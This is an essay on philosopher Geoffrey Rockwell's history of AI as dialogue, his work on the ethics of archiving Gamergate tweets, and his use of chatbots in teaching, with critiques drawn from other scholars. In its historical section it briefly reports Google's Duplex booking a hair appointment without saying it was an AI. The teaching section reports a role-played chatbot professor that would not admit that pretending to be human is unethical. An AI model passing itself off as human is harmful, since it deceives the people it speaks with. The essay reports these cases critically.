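# Geoffrey Rockwell on AI ethics and the history of talk about thinking machines

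## Rockwell's work and his history of AI as dialogue

Geoffrey Rockwell is a philosopher and digital humanist who works as a professor in Edmonton, Canada, at the University of Alberta. Digital humanities is the use of computing to study texts and culture, and the humanistic study of computing itself. Rockwell does both. He builds tools for analysing texts, and writes about the ethics of artificial intelligence and how people have talked about computers since the 1950s.

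Rockwell studied philosophy at Haverford College and the University of Toronto, and wrote his doctoral thesis on philosophical dialogue. In Hidden Histories' oral history conversation *Trading Stories*, he recalls that McMaster University hired him in 1994 for what he believes was Canada's first openly advertised job in humanities computing. He has been at the University of Alberta since 2008, according to its directory page *Geoffrey Rockwell*. By 2021, when he gave the webinar *The Ethics of Datafication and AI*, he was directing the university's Kule Institute for Advanced Study and was associate director of its AI for Society research area. In February 2024 the research organisation CIFAR made him a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. He said in the University of Alberta's *Leading researcher aims to create a meeting of minds* that he saw the appointment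 as part of the programme's expansion beyond computer science. He also sits on the research council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to Amii's *Geoffrey Rockwell*.

Rockwell is probably best known for Voyant Tools, a suite of browser-based text analysis programs he developed with Stéfan Sinclair. A user pastes in a text or uploads a collection, and Voyant counts the words, charts where each one becomes more or less frequent, and lists every occurrence with the words around it. Someone reading a long debate about religion could find in seconds where the word "design" clusters. The reader would still have to go back to the passage to see whether a speaker was defending the argument from design or mocking it. Rockwell and Sinclair's companion book, *Hermeneutica*, is accordingly subtitled *Computer-Assisted Interpretation in the Humanities*. MIT Press published it in 2016, though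 the university's announcement of his chair gives 2022.

### From Socrates to ChatGPT

Rockwell worked on dialogue before he worked on AI. In an edited interview published by Amii (2023), the computer scientist Alona Fyshe asked him how he became interested in AI. He began with his thesis, then discussed the long history of dialogues in AI. He told her that a dialogue lets a writer bring together different positions on a hard question without declaring a winner.

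In *Defining Dialogue*, according to the publisher's abstract, Rockwell (2003) treats a dialogue as an event that an author orchestrates for readers to overhear. The author stays out of sight and uses the script to encourage readers to judge between the characters and the positions they represent. Rockwell borrows the Italian Renaissance writer Sperone Speroni's comparison of dialogue to comedy, as a mixture of voices that each have their own form and content. Drawing on the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, he arrives at a working definition of dialogue as a unity of diverse voices. His main point is that persuasion works in a common way in oral, written and electronic dialogue.

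Persuasion through dialogue can be rough. *On Rockwell on Dialogue* (2008), a blogger's notes on Rockwell's text "A Unity of Voices", describes a reader who nearly identifies with the humiliated respondent, or with the interrogator, then breaks the identification and leaves some faulty reasoning behind. The blogger objects that this model assumes a solitary reader and ignores rereading. The model is also a little hard to reconcile with the idea of dialogue as a form with no declared winner, since the people Socrates questions lose quite often.

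Rockwell told his history of AI as dialogue in a short essay for The Conversation, written sometime between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and February 2024. It begins with Plato and Xenophon, who both showed Socrates doing philosophy by asking questions and reflecting on the answers. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates first shows his mastery of set speeches, then argues that dialogue is better because a speech cannot adapt to the person hearing it. Rockwell extends this criticism to written essays and suggests that chatbots might be adapted to engage a listener as dialogue does.

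In Plato's time, dialogue was a preferred form for philosophy. By 1779, when David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* appeared, it had become an exception, useful for a delicate subject on which an author might not want to take a clear position. Rockwell claims more generally that the genre's popularity "waxes and wanes as the culture of inquiry changes", an idea he traces to *Defining Dialogue*. He writes that its time has come again with chatbots.

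Rockwell begins the machine half of his history with the English mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed an "imitation game" in 1950. In the game, a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine posing as one. Rockwell sees the test as attractive because nobody has to define intelligence first and because it draws on conversation, one of the most human activities.

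ELIZA came next, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It responded like a therapist, asking users what they thought about whatever they had just mentioned. It only spotted keywords and rearranged the user's own sentence, but people confided in it anyway. Rockwell told Fyshe a story he knew from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which Weizenbaum's secretary asked Weizenbaum to leave the room because her conversation with the program had become so personal. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because it converses is now called the ELIZA effect, and Rockwell used the term as the title of his 2023 University of Alberta public lecture.

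The history then covers two episodes at Google. In 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, unveiled Duplex, a voice assistant that booked a hair appointment without identifying itself as an AI. In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine concluded from his conversations with LaMDA, Google's language model for dialogue, that it might be sentient and deserve ethical consideration. His superiors dismissed the transcripts he brought them, and Google put him on paid leave when he went public.

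The sequence ends with ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on a large language model, a system that learns to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text. Rockwell told Fyshe in December 2023 that such a model does not understand what people write the way they do. It predicts which words should come next. The ELIZA effect is a good reason to distrust the impression of understanding that a chatbot gives. But it doesn't show how much a given system understands, because people would form that impression whether or not the system understood them. Judging that requires other evidence, about what the system can do or how it works inside.

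The theory in *Defining Dialogue* fits Duplex and LaMDA surprisingly well. Pichai played the Duplex call to an audience, and Lemoine took his transcripts to people who had to judge between him and the machine's apparent claims about itself. Both audiences were eavesdroppers in the book's sense. A person alone with ELIZA or ChatGPT lacks a reader's safe distance from the argument, because nobody has scripted both voices and nobody is listening in. Turing's game also differs from dialogue as Rockwell describes it, because it ends with a verdict, which he says dialogue lets a writer avoid.

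The rise-and-fall claim has a related problem. When dialogue went in or out of fashion among philosophers, writers were choosing a form that suited how they inquired, but its latest return began when a company chose an interface. That choice might later change the culture of inquiry, but it doesn't seem to have been caused by a change in that culture.

### Why the chatbot drew the crowd

In the university's February 2024 announcement, Rockwell said that nobody was paying much attention to AI until someone developed a large language model and optimised it for dialogue, and that public interest then exploded.

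Rockwell's remark is wrong if taken literally. According to the same announcement, the chair programme to which CIFAR had just appointed him dates from 2017, as part of a federal strategy to spread AI through Canada's economy. Governments and companies were already giving AI a great deal of attention before ChatGPT. The remark is much more accurate as a claim about the general public. OpenAI had offered GPT-3, an earlier model in the same family, since 2020, and relatively few people outside the field noticed. ChatGPT let people use a successor through a chat window, but it was also free to anyone with a browser, and Rockwell's remark does not separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the price.

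Sceptics writing shortly before ChatGPT lend Rockwell some support, because they too treated conversation as the threshold that mattered. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith set aside machine consciousness and asked only whether machines could interpret complex texts and hold a dialogue with people. They concluded that nothing from ELIZA to Siri and Alexa had come close. With newer chatbots that is no longer true, and ChatGPT crossed the threshold in public.

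### The rival image of the giant brain

People who wrote about early computers could also picture them as brains, and that image was usually more prominent than the talking machine. *Interview Studies and Talking Interfaces* (2026), an essay on a University of Birmingham site, compares the two. It proposes thinking of computers as talking machines, but concedes that "giant electronic vocal cords" never caught on as a metaphor, perhaps because a larynx is harder to picture than a brain. It still argues that the talking machine has dominated thinking about computers since the first modern ones. If so, Rockwell has recovered an idea that the popular imagery hid.

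Thomas Haigh, in *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM, traces the image of the computer as a brain to the design of the modern computer. In 1945 John von Neumann described the logical elements of a planned machine as neurons, its parts as organs and its storage as memory. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley published the first popular book on computers, *Giant Brains: Or, Machines That Think*. Berkeley counted a machine as a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it from one part to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. Readers could build a machine that met these criteria at home from relays, two light bulbs and a pair of paper tape readers.

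In Rockwell's sequence, Turing's test is the point at which dialogue enters computing, but Haigh presents it as a retreat from Berkeley's earlier claim that every computer thinks. Turing's paper belonged to a more modest line of argument, in which only certain hard activities, such as using language, would count as thought. Both readings can be true, but only Haigh's explains why anyone in 1950 needed a test.

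Rockwell's own earlier research also found computers described as brains. *Computing in Canada*, a 2011 conference abstract by Rockwell, Smith and colleagues, describes a search of the archive of the *Globe and Mail*, a national newspaper, for every use of the word "computer". The team coded the articles for features including the kind of application, the gender of the people named and any talk of the computer as a "brain". The earliest use, from 1897, referred to a human job. The first mention of a digital computer came in October 1950, deep in a business report. A year later, the paper ran the headline "Junior Electronic Brain Cost $100,000", about a machine at the University of Toronto, and in 1957 it reported on a string quartet composed by an "electronic brain" in Illinois. The abstract shows that the image was current but not how dominant it was, because it does not count the stories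 that used the phrase. The nearest thing to conversation in these stories is the idea of a general-purpose "inquiry engine" to which academics from any field could bring their questions.

Natale and Ballatore worked on a larger scale in *Imagining the thinking machine*. They collected articles published between 1950 and 1975 in two magazines for scientifically literate readers, 1,240 from *Scientific American* and about 600 from *New Scientist*, and closely read about 100 from each. They found three recurring patterns in what they call the AI myth, meaning a living cultural story that may or may not be true.

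One pattern was borrowing words from other fields. In 1971 *New Scientist* ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" over a report on a robot that could gather information about objects by touch. Another was predicting that present failures would later be overcome. In 1964 a contributor was sure that within twenty years a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of cities. The remaining pattern was constant controversy. In 1951, before the field had a name, the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it.

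Natale and Ballatore acknowledge that their method has limits. Nobody can say precisely who read the magazines, and two magazines aimed at experts may give a narrow view of a public myth. But the choice of magazines does support one of their more interesting findings, that leading researchers, writing under their own names, made the same exaggerated claims as journalists. An older account had blamed journalists for the exaggerations and credited computer scientists with resisting them.

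Some of this closely matches Rockwell's own complaint about borrowed words. When Fyshe asked whether "think" and "understand" were the right words for language models, he replied that it was already too late once people had coined the phrase "artificial intelligence". Natale and Ballatore also argue that believers and sceptics together kept the myth alive, in what they call a "dialogic relationship", because their quarrel drew attention, rather than critics simply discrediting it after a period of hype. This gives Rockwell's theme of AI as dialogue a second meaning, in which people talk to each other about machines rather than with them.

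Rockwell is writing a book on both the conversations people have about AI and those they can have with chatbots, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Rockwell*, which still listed it as work in progress in 2026. In the meantime, he and N. Hegde published a chapter, "Thinking-through the ethics of artificial intelligence" (2025), listed in Toronto Metropolitan University's *Geoffrey Rockwell*. Until the book is published, his history of AI as dialogue consists of a newspaper-length essay, an edited interview and some remarks to a university news office, so a few of its gaps may be due only to lack of space.

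### Chess, vision and robots

A history of AI that runs from ELIZA to Duplex has large gaps, though. Haigh describes *Computers and Thought*, a 1960s collection that did much to set the new field's topics. Its sections covered game playing, theorem proving, answering questions in natural language, computer vision, automatic learning and decision making. Only question answering is close to conversation. The history also leaves out work at the Stanford Research Institute, where researchers were programming a robot called Shakey to find its way around and in 1968 published A*, which became a standard method for planning routes.

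Chess is probably the most awkward omission from Rockwell's history, because for decades the public saw it as a sign of high intelligence, the role he gives to dialogue. Researchers also hoped that a chess-playing program would help explain the human mind. Then programs learned to beat grandmasters by methods quite unlike human thought, and, as Haigh puts it, people collectively agreed that playing chess does not need intelligence. The ELIZA effect suggests that conversation outlasted chess as the popular test because people can talk to a program about their troubles, which a chess game doesn't allow. A history that included both could make that argument properly.

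Rockwell's history also has a technical gap. Haigh notes that AI now means, almost exclusively, neural networks that train themselves on large sets of data, which he calls a profound break with earlier approaches. The early work on such networks came out of cybernetics, the postwar study of control in animals and machines. By the 1970s, researchers who preferred to program computers with explicit symbols and rules had pushed that work to the margins. ELIZA contributed nothing to the development of neural networks. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum, reports that many people consider ELIZA the precursor of generative AI. That is fair as a description of the user's experience, but the engineering descends mostly from work on pattern recognition, which a history of conversations has no reason to mention. Rockwell's account therefore explains how people received ChatGPT much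 better than it explains how building it became possible.

Other historians centre the history of AI on work, where Rockwell centres it on dialogue. Simos, Konstantis and colleagues, in *AI Can Be Analogous to Steam Power*, divide the postwar history of AI into a period of talk about a post-industrial society and a later one of talk about a fourth industrial revolution, and tie both to computer automation. The *Globe and Mail* articles give this emphasis on work some support. In 1964 the newspaper gave a full page to the question "Will Computers Replace the Working Girl?" Women did most of the clerical work that offices were automating, while advertisements for programmers ran under "Help Wanted Male". Typists therefore had good reason to care about computers, whether or not the machines could hold a conversation.

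Beguš (2025), in *Artificial Humanities*, also focuses on language but starts from a different source, the myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor whose statue comes to life. She connects the myth to the Turing test and the ELIZA effect through Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, from which Weizenbaum took the name of his program. In the play, a man teaches a woman to speak so that others will take her for a duchess. This is arguably closer to Duplex booking a hair appointment than anything in Plato, because Plato's Socrates does not try to pass for someone else.

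Haigh also observes that early AI researchers had demonstration programs that worked only in very specific situations, and that the same few dialogue transcripts kept reappearing in classrooms and textbooks in place of methods that would work generally. Most of the landmarks in Rockwell's sequence (the secretary, the hair appointment, Lemoine's transcripts) also survive as a memorable exchange or an anecdote about one. They are good evidence of what impressed people, but someone selected each one because it was impressive, and the dull or broken conversations that the same programs produced have mostly dropped out of the record.

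## The Gamergate archive and the ethics of collecting data about people

In 2014 Rockwell faced the opposite problem, a record that contained too much. That August a game designer's former boyfriend posted a vicious attack on her online, accusing her and the gaming press of corruption. The post set off a culture war over who belonged in gaming, much of it on Twitter under the hashtag #gamergate. People sent rape and death threats to prominent developers and journalists, and published some of their home addresses.

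Rockwell's team in Alberta happened to be trying out Twarc, a tool for capturing tweets, when Gamergate began. In *Information Wants to Be Free, Or Does It?*, Rockwell and Berendt (2017) recall that the team started scraping the hashtag because Gamergate seemed an important moment in videogame culture. The team also collected material from 4chan and 8chan, two mostly anonymous forums where Gamergate supporters organised some of their campaigns. By the time of the conference paper *Gamergate Predicting the Present*, Rockwell, Budac and colleagues (2020) had over 11 million tweets.

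Collecting all this was easy. The team did not realise they had to ask whether they should archive and share it at all until they began depositing it in a university repository. The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to be studied, and some of the tweets attacked other people, who had even less say.

### Research or spying?

Rockwell was already working on a broader version of this question. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance by the United States and its allies. One system, Dishfire, reportedly gathered nearly 200 million text messages a day. At a research retreat the next year, scholars began discussing ethics and big data, and Rockwell later wrote a paper with Bettina Berendt and Marco Büchler. According to the abstract in Digital Humanities Now's *Is it Research or is it Spying?* (2015), they asked how to be a "knowledge scientist" after Snowden, when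 researchers and their students might be helping to build a surveillance society.

The three addressed AI, computational linguistics and the digital humanities together. According to the abstract, they place their own view among the typical ones on how computer technology relates to its uses in such a society, look for lessons in other fields, and propose ways to take up the question in teaching and research. The subtitle begins "Thinking-Through Ethics", and a note in the paper explains "thinking-through" as a playful etymology of "dialogue", from the Greek for "through" and "thought". Rockwell and Berendt later restated the case for teaching, arguing that because students in these fields get jobs in corporate analytics and intelligence services, their teachers have a responsibility to encourage them to think about the ethics of the work.

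Other digital humanists had the same worry. In *On Ethical Issues of Digital Humanities*, Rehbein (2015) recalls a rumour at the field's 2012 conference in Hamburg that a secret service was there to recruit people who could interpret ambiguous and uncertain data. He never found out whether the rumour was true, but it made him notice that a method for drawing a psychological profile of a historical figure from old texts would also work on a living person. He calls this a dual-use problem. He rejects the view that technology is neutral until somebody applies it, and argues that scholars who develop a method share responsibility for it with those who use it.

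It is harder to say how far that responsibility should reach. In *Weaponizing the Digital Humanities*, Shirazi quotes a scholar named Meister, who thought that a community committed to sharing its research could not stop anyone from exploiting that research. Rockwell replied by asking whether the field's code of conduct should cover surveillance. A code could bind the members of a scholarly association, but not outsiders such as an intelligence agency that downloads their software.

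### Does information want to be free?

In their 2017 essay, Rockwell and Berendt turned from how people use data to how they create it. They deliberately chose the awkward word "datafication" over "digitization". Digitization is a narrow task, such as scanning a book, while datafication also includes deciding what to capture and with what equipment, then describing the results, storing them and making them accessible. Someone could have chosen differently at each step. In the Gamergate project, for example, the choice of a hashtag determined whose tweets the team would collect.

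Rockwell and Berendt also thought that surveillance had changed. Someone spying on a person once had to steam open letters or listen in on phone calls, then write a report. Now people photograph themselves, post the pictures and invite their friends to label them. Scholars benefit from the same change. They used to work through an archive's papers with an archivist, who might raise objections. Now a researcher can scrape data and deposit it in a repository without consulting an archivist, so Rockwell and Berendt concluded that scholars must learn to think about what they keep, as archivists have.

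Against this, there are serious arguments for making information open, and the essay works through four of them.

The first comes from freedom of information, which the UN General Assembly called a fundamental human right in 1946. Voters can't hold a government to account without knowing what it does. People also need information to learn, which suggests a pyramid with data at the bottom and wisdom at the top. Rockwell and Berendt accept the political argument but reject the pyramid. Data may be necessary for knowledge, but having more of it doesn't make anyone wiser, especially if nobody has time to look after it.

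Freedom of expression protects the exchange of ideas, and arguably the making of archives too. But this freedom belongs to people, and it doesn't follow that everything they express should be open to all. Someone who digitises another person's words assumes that the speaker wanted to share them widely, which may be false.

IFLA, the international library federation, rejects restrictions on access in its code of ethics, with an exception mainly for privacy. Rockwell and Berendt think the code understates how much care librarians take in practice over what they hold.

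The free software movement has probably had the most influence on people who work with computers. Its supporters define free software as software that users may share, study and modify. Rockwell and Berendt admire the ethic of sharing, but object that it is based on an imagined community of equals. People who can't code, or whose only income comes from their code, have much less to gain from a gift economy.

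Rockwell and Berendt's title quotes the slogan "information wants to be free," which Stewart Brand coined at the first Hackers Conference in 1984. Brand added that information also wants to be expensive, because it is so valuable, but people usually forget that half. Rockwell and Berendt read the slogan fairly charitably, taking the "desire" to be a result of the thousands of years people have spent designing ways to make information move easily and resist censorship. But they worry about the slogan's fatalism, because anyone who believes that information will get out whatever happens has no reason to ask whether to release it. They reply that people make these decisions and have to take responsibility for them.

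That seems right, although few people who repeat the slogan take it literally. They usually mean that copying is easy and that nobody can recall a copy once it has spread. This is true, and it is also a reason to take more care before releasing something.

### Whose stories are they?

Rockwell and Berendt also set out the arguments for restraint. Privacy matters because information is tied to a person, whose autonomy may suffer when it circulates. Privacy includes the freedom to disclose information as well as to hide it. But most privacy law protects individuals, so it does little when a story belongs to a group.

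The group is central to what they call Aboriginal knowledge. They warn that this knowledge is not one thing and that defining it would distort it. Still, in many communities people tell a story at the right moment to the right listener, and the story belongs to the community over time, so one member cannot consent on everyone's behalf. An open archive offers the story to everybody at once, whether or not they are ready for it.

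Ignorance studies, which examines the causes and uses of not knowing, gives them a more general reason to doubt that more knowledge is always better. Some scholars in the field defend a right not to know, for example about one's own health. This is the weakest part of the case, because a patient's right to decline a test result has little bearing on whether a scholar should archive someone else's stories.

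The philosopher Linda Alcoff's work on speaking for others gives them much more. They adapt it to identify three dangers:

- Scholars may represent people who had no part in the digitising and never agreed to it.
- A well-funded archive may drown out those people's own attempts to speak.
- Academics bring authority and biases that come with their position, and with the technology they use.

Alcoff knew that no formula settles who may speak for whom, and that people with power sometimes ought to speak up for those without it. Rockwell and Berendt apply the question to their own project, asking what right a critic of Gamergate has to build its archive. Gamergate is an odd fit for the essay because most of its other examples concern people with less power than the scholars who record them, while many people who used the hashtag wanted attention and some were harassing others. The people with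 most to fear from the archive were often those whom the tweets attacked, and respect for a speaker's voice doesn't protect them because they weren't the speakers.

The essay deliberately ends without a solution. Rockwell and Berendt accept that a code of conduct might be a good start, but they want a continuing practice that respects differences between people and in how they tell their stories. They consider a technical proposal from Todd Presner's work on the Shoah Foundation's video testimonies of genocide. Expert annotators label each testimony, and those labels limit what users can find, so Presner suggests letting users add their own. Rockwell and Berendt see promise in this but expect it to bring spam and hate speech. They look instead to the ethics of care, which starts from relationships and the duties they create, while other theories start from general rules or total benefit.

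### Care in practice

In *Applying an Ethics of Care to Internet Research*, Suomela, Chee and colleagues (2019), including Rockwell and Berendt, describe how the Gamergate team approached the question of what an ethics of care required it to delete from its 11 million tweets. The team did not start with this approach. In a conference abstract, *GamerGate and Digital Humanities*, Suomela, Chee and colleagues (2017) say that they first thought one round of reflection on Twitter data had settled the ethical questions. They then moved to a repeated process, partly because they belonged to a larger project on diversity in games that had adopted the ethics of care.

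The team's biggest decision was to collect 4chan and 8chan material for a few months and then delete it unused. Graduate students and postdocs did most of the analysis, so they would have had to read it. The 4chan sample was small compared with the tweets, and the team already had evidence of misogyny and threats from elsewhere. Colleagues had also asked whether preserving harassment might repeat it.

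The team posted a subset of its data in the university's repository in 2015, because its members believed in openness as a general principle and hoped for some dialogue with people who disagreed. One Gamergate supporter replied on Reddit that the tweets proved the opposite of what the researchers had found. To protect the students, the team gave the public a group email address and let each student limit how often their name appeared on papers and data sets. Suomela and colleagues admit that limiting names had a drawback, because women were more likely to be targeted and so had more reason to give up credit for their work.

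The researchers had less control over the privacy of the people who tweeted. They reported results in aggregate and did not name the sources of quotations, but anyone could paste a quotation into a search engine and find its author. They also worried that someone who supported Gamergate in 2014 might later change their mind and find the old tweets embarrassing, or lose a job over them.

The argument about the students is persuasive. The claim that the forum posts would probably not have changed the findings is weaker, because the team had not analysed them and knew that 4chan was a major channel for Gamergate. A historian studying how a campaign on Twitter began might need those posts, which both forums delete after a while.

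Care also gives little help when relationships conflict. A woman who received threats might want them erased, or might want a record in case anyone later denies that they happened. Suomela and colleagues describe the tension in their decision as real and perhaps unresolvable, and accept that others might have chosen differently. The approach did take into account people whom a standard ethics review tends to overlook, above all the students.

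### The case against holding back

Brian Schram and Jennifer Whitson, who work on surveillance, welcomed the 2017 essay but thought its advice could backfire. *Why a Humanist Ethics of Datafication Can't Survive a Posthuman World* (Schram and Whitson 2018) argues that a few companies can extract and interpret information about nearly everyone in the developed world. If scholars build small, careful archives while companies collect without restraint, the gap between them grows, and nobody outside a company could check what it claims to have learned from its data. As for stories that a community wants to keep to itself, they reply that companies and governments are already digitising them, with or without permission.

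The point about checking is a good one, because researchers need a lot of data about how an algorithm treats people to show that it discriminates in housing or job adverts. A scholar who refuses on principle to collect any can't do that work. But the need to examine what companies do doesn't justify collecting everything they hold. Putting a sacred story in a university archive doesn't reduce the power of a company that already has it, and if the archive is open, companies that haven't found the story yet can get it there. The fact that others already collect such material also doesn't settle whether a scholar should.

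Schram and Whitson next object that withdrawing from the record is a privilege. Someone who depends on social assistance, or has a police or immigration file, cannot do it. Those who can tend to be better off, and they may benefit from an archive that reproduces old discrimination against everybody else. This is a strong argument against leaving data protection to individual choice. It is a weaker argument against Rockwell and Berendt, who mostly ask collectors to show restraint, which also protects people who cannot opt out. But digital humanists don't run police databases, so an ethics for scholars doesn't address the most serious cases. Schram and Whitson are right that companies need to be regulated as well.

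Schram and Whitson's last and most sweeping claim is that an ethics centred on people may already be obsolete, because most data rarely points back to a human being and sensors now record oceans, rocks and plants. They add that putting human privacy first could even mean losing data that would help to heal a damaged planet. This is much less convincing. A thermometer in the sea raises none of the problems that a threatening tweet does, and those problems remain however much data we collect about the sea. The argument is also hard to reconcile with an earlier one. Schram and Whitson object that digital information has no story in it until someone interprets it, yet they hope that oceans and minerals can now enter "their own histories and narratives" into the archive.

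The 2019 article does not mention this reply, although its journal accepted it four months after the reply appeared. It does partly answer the reply, because the team deleted the forum posts but kept millions of tweets and published some of them. The team was recommending that researchers be selective about data rather than avoid it entirely. The team also raises a danger that Schram and Whitson missed, which is that a researcher who decides what counts as harm to other people gains power over them, even with kind intentions, and may leave the weaker party worse off.

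### From archives to training data

In his 2021 webinar, Rockwell applied the argument to AI. According to the announcement, everyone wants AI to be responsible and trustworthy, but principles and checklists are not enough. He proposed looking at the data AI systems learn from, especially to avoid bias. He argued that humanists have long experience of curating the cultural record and should advocate "an ethic of care and repair" for digital archives, whose effects can cascade.

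An archive's effects spread because people copy it. If fifty people consult a collection with a flawed label, some of them will be misled, but if developers train a model on the collection, the flaw may reach everyone who uses the model. The flaw also becomes harder to repair. The Gamergate team could delete a folder, and a developer can remove a text from a training set just as easily, but removing the text does not change a model already trained on it, and retraining from the start is expensive.

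Rockwell and Berendt wrote in 2017 that more data is not necessarily better, and that still holds as a point about wisdom. But language models have since become far more capable, partly because developers trained them on far more text. Developers therefore have a much stronger reason to collect everything than digital humanists had then, and an appeal to care has to outweigh that reason.

Suppose a small Indigenous community has recorded two hundred stories from its elders and put transcripts on a public website so that children who have moved to the city can read them. A developer is considering adding the site to a training set.

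Rockwell and Berendt would begin with the decision to capture the stories. The community put them online for its children, which doesn't mean it offered them for any other use. The next question is who could agree to a new use. The person who runs the website can't agree alone, and neither can the elder who told a particular story, if it belongs to the community over time. Some stories may also be only for certain listeners or a certain season. A website can carry a note asking readers to respect that, but a model trained on the text may retell the story to anyone, at any time, without the note.

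Alcoff's dangers also apply here, and are more serious than they were with Gamergate. If a chatbot can produce a fluent version of a story on demand, a child in the city may ask it instead of ringing their grandmother. The chatbot may also get the story wrong or blend it with a neighbouring people's, and the community would have no obvious way to correct the error.

A developer could work through all this for one community. They could visit, meet the elders more than once and agree on terms, perhaps including some stories and leaving others out. It might take a year. But a large training set draws on a vast number of websites. If there were a million and each took just one hour, the job would take about five hundred people a full year, and an hour is far too short to learn who may speak for a community.

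Ethics committees are unlikely to intervene. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that many current guidelines exempt publicly available and repurposed datasets from review. The two hundred stories could therefore be added to a training set without anyone having to ask these questions.

Developers could leave out such material by default and include it only when a community offers it. That would be much better than taking everything, but it is still a rule, and Rockwell and Berendt turned to care because they doubted that rules would be enough. Someone would also have to recognise the stories, including copies that other people have posted elsewhere without naming the source.

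Schram and Whitson have a point that a community could lose something by refusing, even if everyone respected the refusal. Developers would still train the model on whatever missionaries, officials and tourists had written about the community, and its answers would describe the community in their terms. Some communities might decide that this is worse than taking part, while others might rather be misdescribed by outsiders than hand over their stories. A developer cannot find out what a community prefers without asking, and asking takes the time that collecting at this scale was meant to save.

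## Teaching and thinking with chatbots

Although Rockwell had urged scholars to slow down before collecting data, he was quick to try chatbots in his teaching. In his essay for The Conversation, written while ChatGPT was still new, he invited readers to talk to an ethics professor he had created on Character.AI, a service where users make up a character and the software plays the part. Users could question the professor and keep the exchange as a written dialogue, which Rockwell pointed out they could not do with a textbook.

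He also described a classroom exercise in which he asked students to generate dialogues with various chatbots. The exercise raised the questions of what a dialogue is for, how to script a good one and how to judge it. If a student asks for an argument between a doctor and a patient's daughter about whether to tell the patient the truth, the two characters will quite possibly take polite turns and agree by the end. Plato's characters lose their tempers, and one of them, Euthyphro, ends the conversation by saying he has to be somewhere else. This difference gives the student a reason to study how Plato wrote, and Rockwell hoped that students would reread ancient dialogues for this purpose.

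The University of Alberta described the exercise a little differently, saying that students write a series of questions for the ethics professor. This makes the student one of the speakers, whereas generating a dialogue puts the student closer to the role of author, who has to think about both sides. Neither account reports results, so the exercise is best treated as an experienced teacher's proposal.

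Rockwell's answer to the worry about plagiarism was to teach students to use AI writing assistants openly. They could get ideas from a chatbot, look for other approaches to a topic, and edit the results into a coherent whole. He did some of this himself in his essay, which quotes and labels three passages by the AI in Lex.page, a writing tool. The passages are competent and rather bland, but one is useful, perhaps unintentionally, because it differs from his own account of Turing's test. Rockwell describes the judge as conversing with an AI, while the Lex.page passage has the judge conversing with two parties, one of them a machine, as in Turing's paper. A student who noticed the difference would have had to look up Turing to settle it.

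Rockwell warned readers not to trust everything the professor said, and noted that Character.AI told users that its characters made everything up. He reported that he could not get the professor to admit that it is unethical to fool people by pretending to be human, and suggested that readers might do better. This is weak evidence about the model's ethics, because a role-playing service has good reason to keep its characters in role. Plato could make the people Socrates refutes give in because he wrote their lines, but Rockwell had no such control over the professor.

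### What a language model does besides predict

Rockwell argued for AI literacy in his 2023 Amii interview, saying that a language model predicts words and does not understand as people do. He thought computer scientists were aware of this, but perhaps not the public or even philosophers.

His claim conflates how developers train a model with what the trained model does. During training, the model guesses the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous amount of text, and the training process adjusts it to improve its guesses. Developers then usually train a chatbot further, for example on people's ratings of its answers. Neither stage determines how the model arrives at a guess. Similarly, two students can prepare for the same exam in different ways, one by memorising old answers and the other by working out the principle.

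In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use this distinction to argue that models can have a kind of understanding. They draw on research into the inner workings of models, including the discovery of a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in pictures. When researchers forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum, Claude wrote that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affected the model's output and was not a mere by-product.

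Beckmann and Queloz count such patterns as the lowest of three levels of understanding, because the patterns connect many descriptions of one thing. The second level is keeping track of facts about the world, and the third is finding a principle that unifies many facts. But Beckmann and Queloz stress that models use cruder shortcuts alongside these mechanisms, and that this mixture differs from human thought.

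A test with rhymes shows how hard it can be to tell what a model is doing. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and looked at their internal activity at the line break. In the larger models, they could often tell from this activity which word would end the second line, before the model had written any of it. To test whether the models were using this information to plan the rhyme, they replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the best swap made the second line end in the other rhyme 63 percent of the time. In the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested, swapping had almost no effect, because those models still relied on the last word of the first line.

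The swaps used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63 percent figure is rough. Still, at least one model uses information about the end of a line before writing the beginning. "It predicts the next word" accurately describes that model's output but leaves out this important part of how the model produces it.

Beckmann and Queloz would agree with Rockwell's more careful wording, that models don't understand "the way you understand", and it holds up well, but the suggestion that models predict *instead* of understanding does not. This matters for AI literacy because students who learn that a chatbot only guesses words will expect it to fail at anything hard. When they see current models succeed so often, they may stop listening to warnings altogether. It would be better to teach them that a fluent answer may rest on a sound grasp of the subject or on a shortcut, and that they can't tell which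 from the prose. This supports Rockwell's advice to check what chatbots say at least as well as his own account does.

### Arguing with a machine for a grade

Smithson and Zweber, two philosophers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, went further than Rockwell and graded students on their arguments with a chatbot. In *Reviving the Philosophical Dialogue with Large Language Models*, they propose that introductory courses shift from papers towards these dialogues. The student debates a philosophical question with ChatGPT and hands in a link to the unedited conversation. They propose this partly because of cheating, and partly because a dialogue makes the student's thinking much easier to see. Teachers often can't tell from a paper whether the student understood an argument.

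In 2023 they suspected cheating in two of the more than 500 dialogues they graded, but successfully prosecuted dozens of cases from more than 300 papers. They argue that faking a dialogue is laborious because the student has to copy each reply back and forth between two chats and get ChatGPT to do things it did not readily do, such as asking for clarification or pointing out a misstep.

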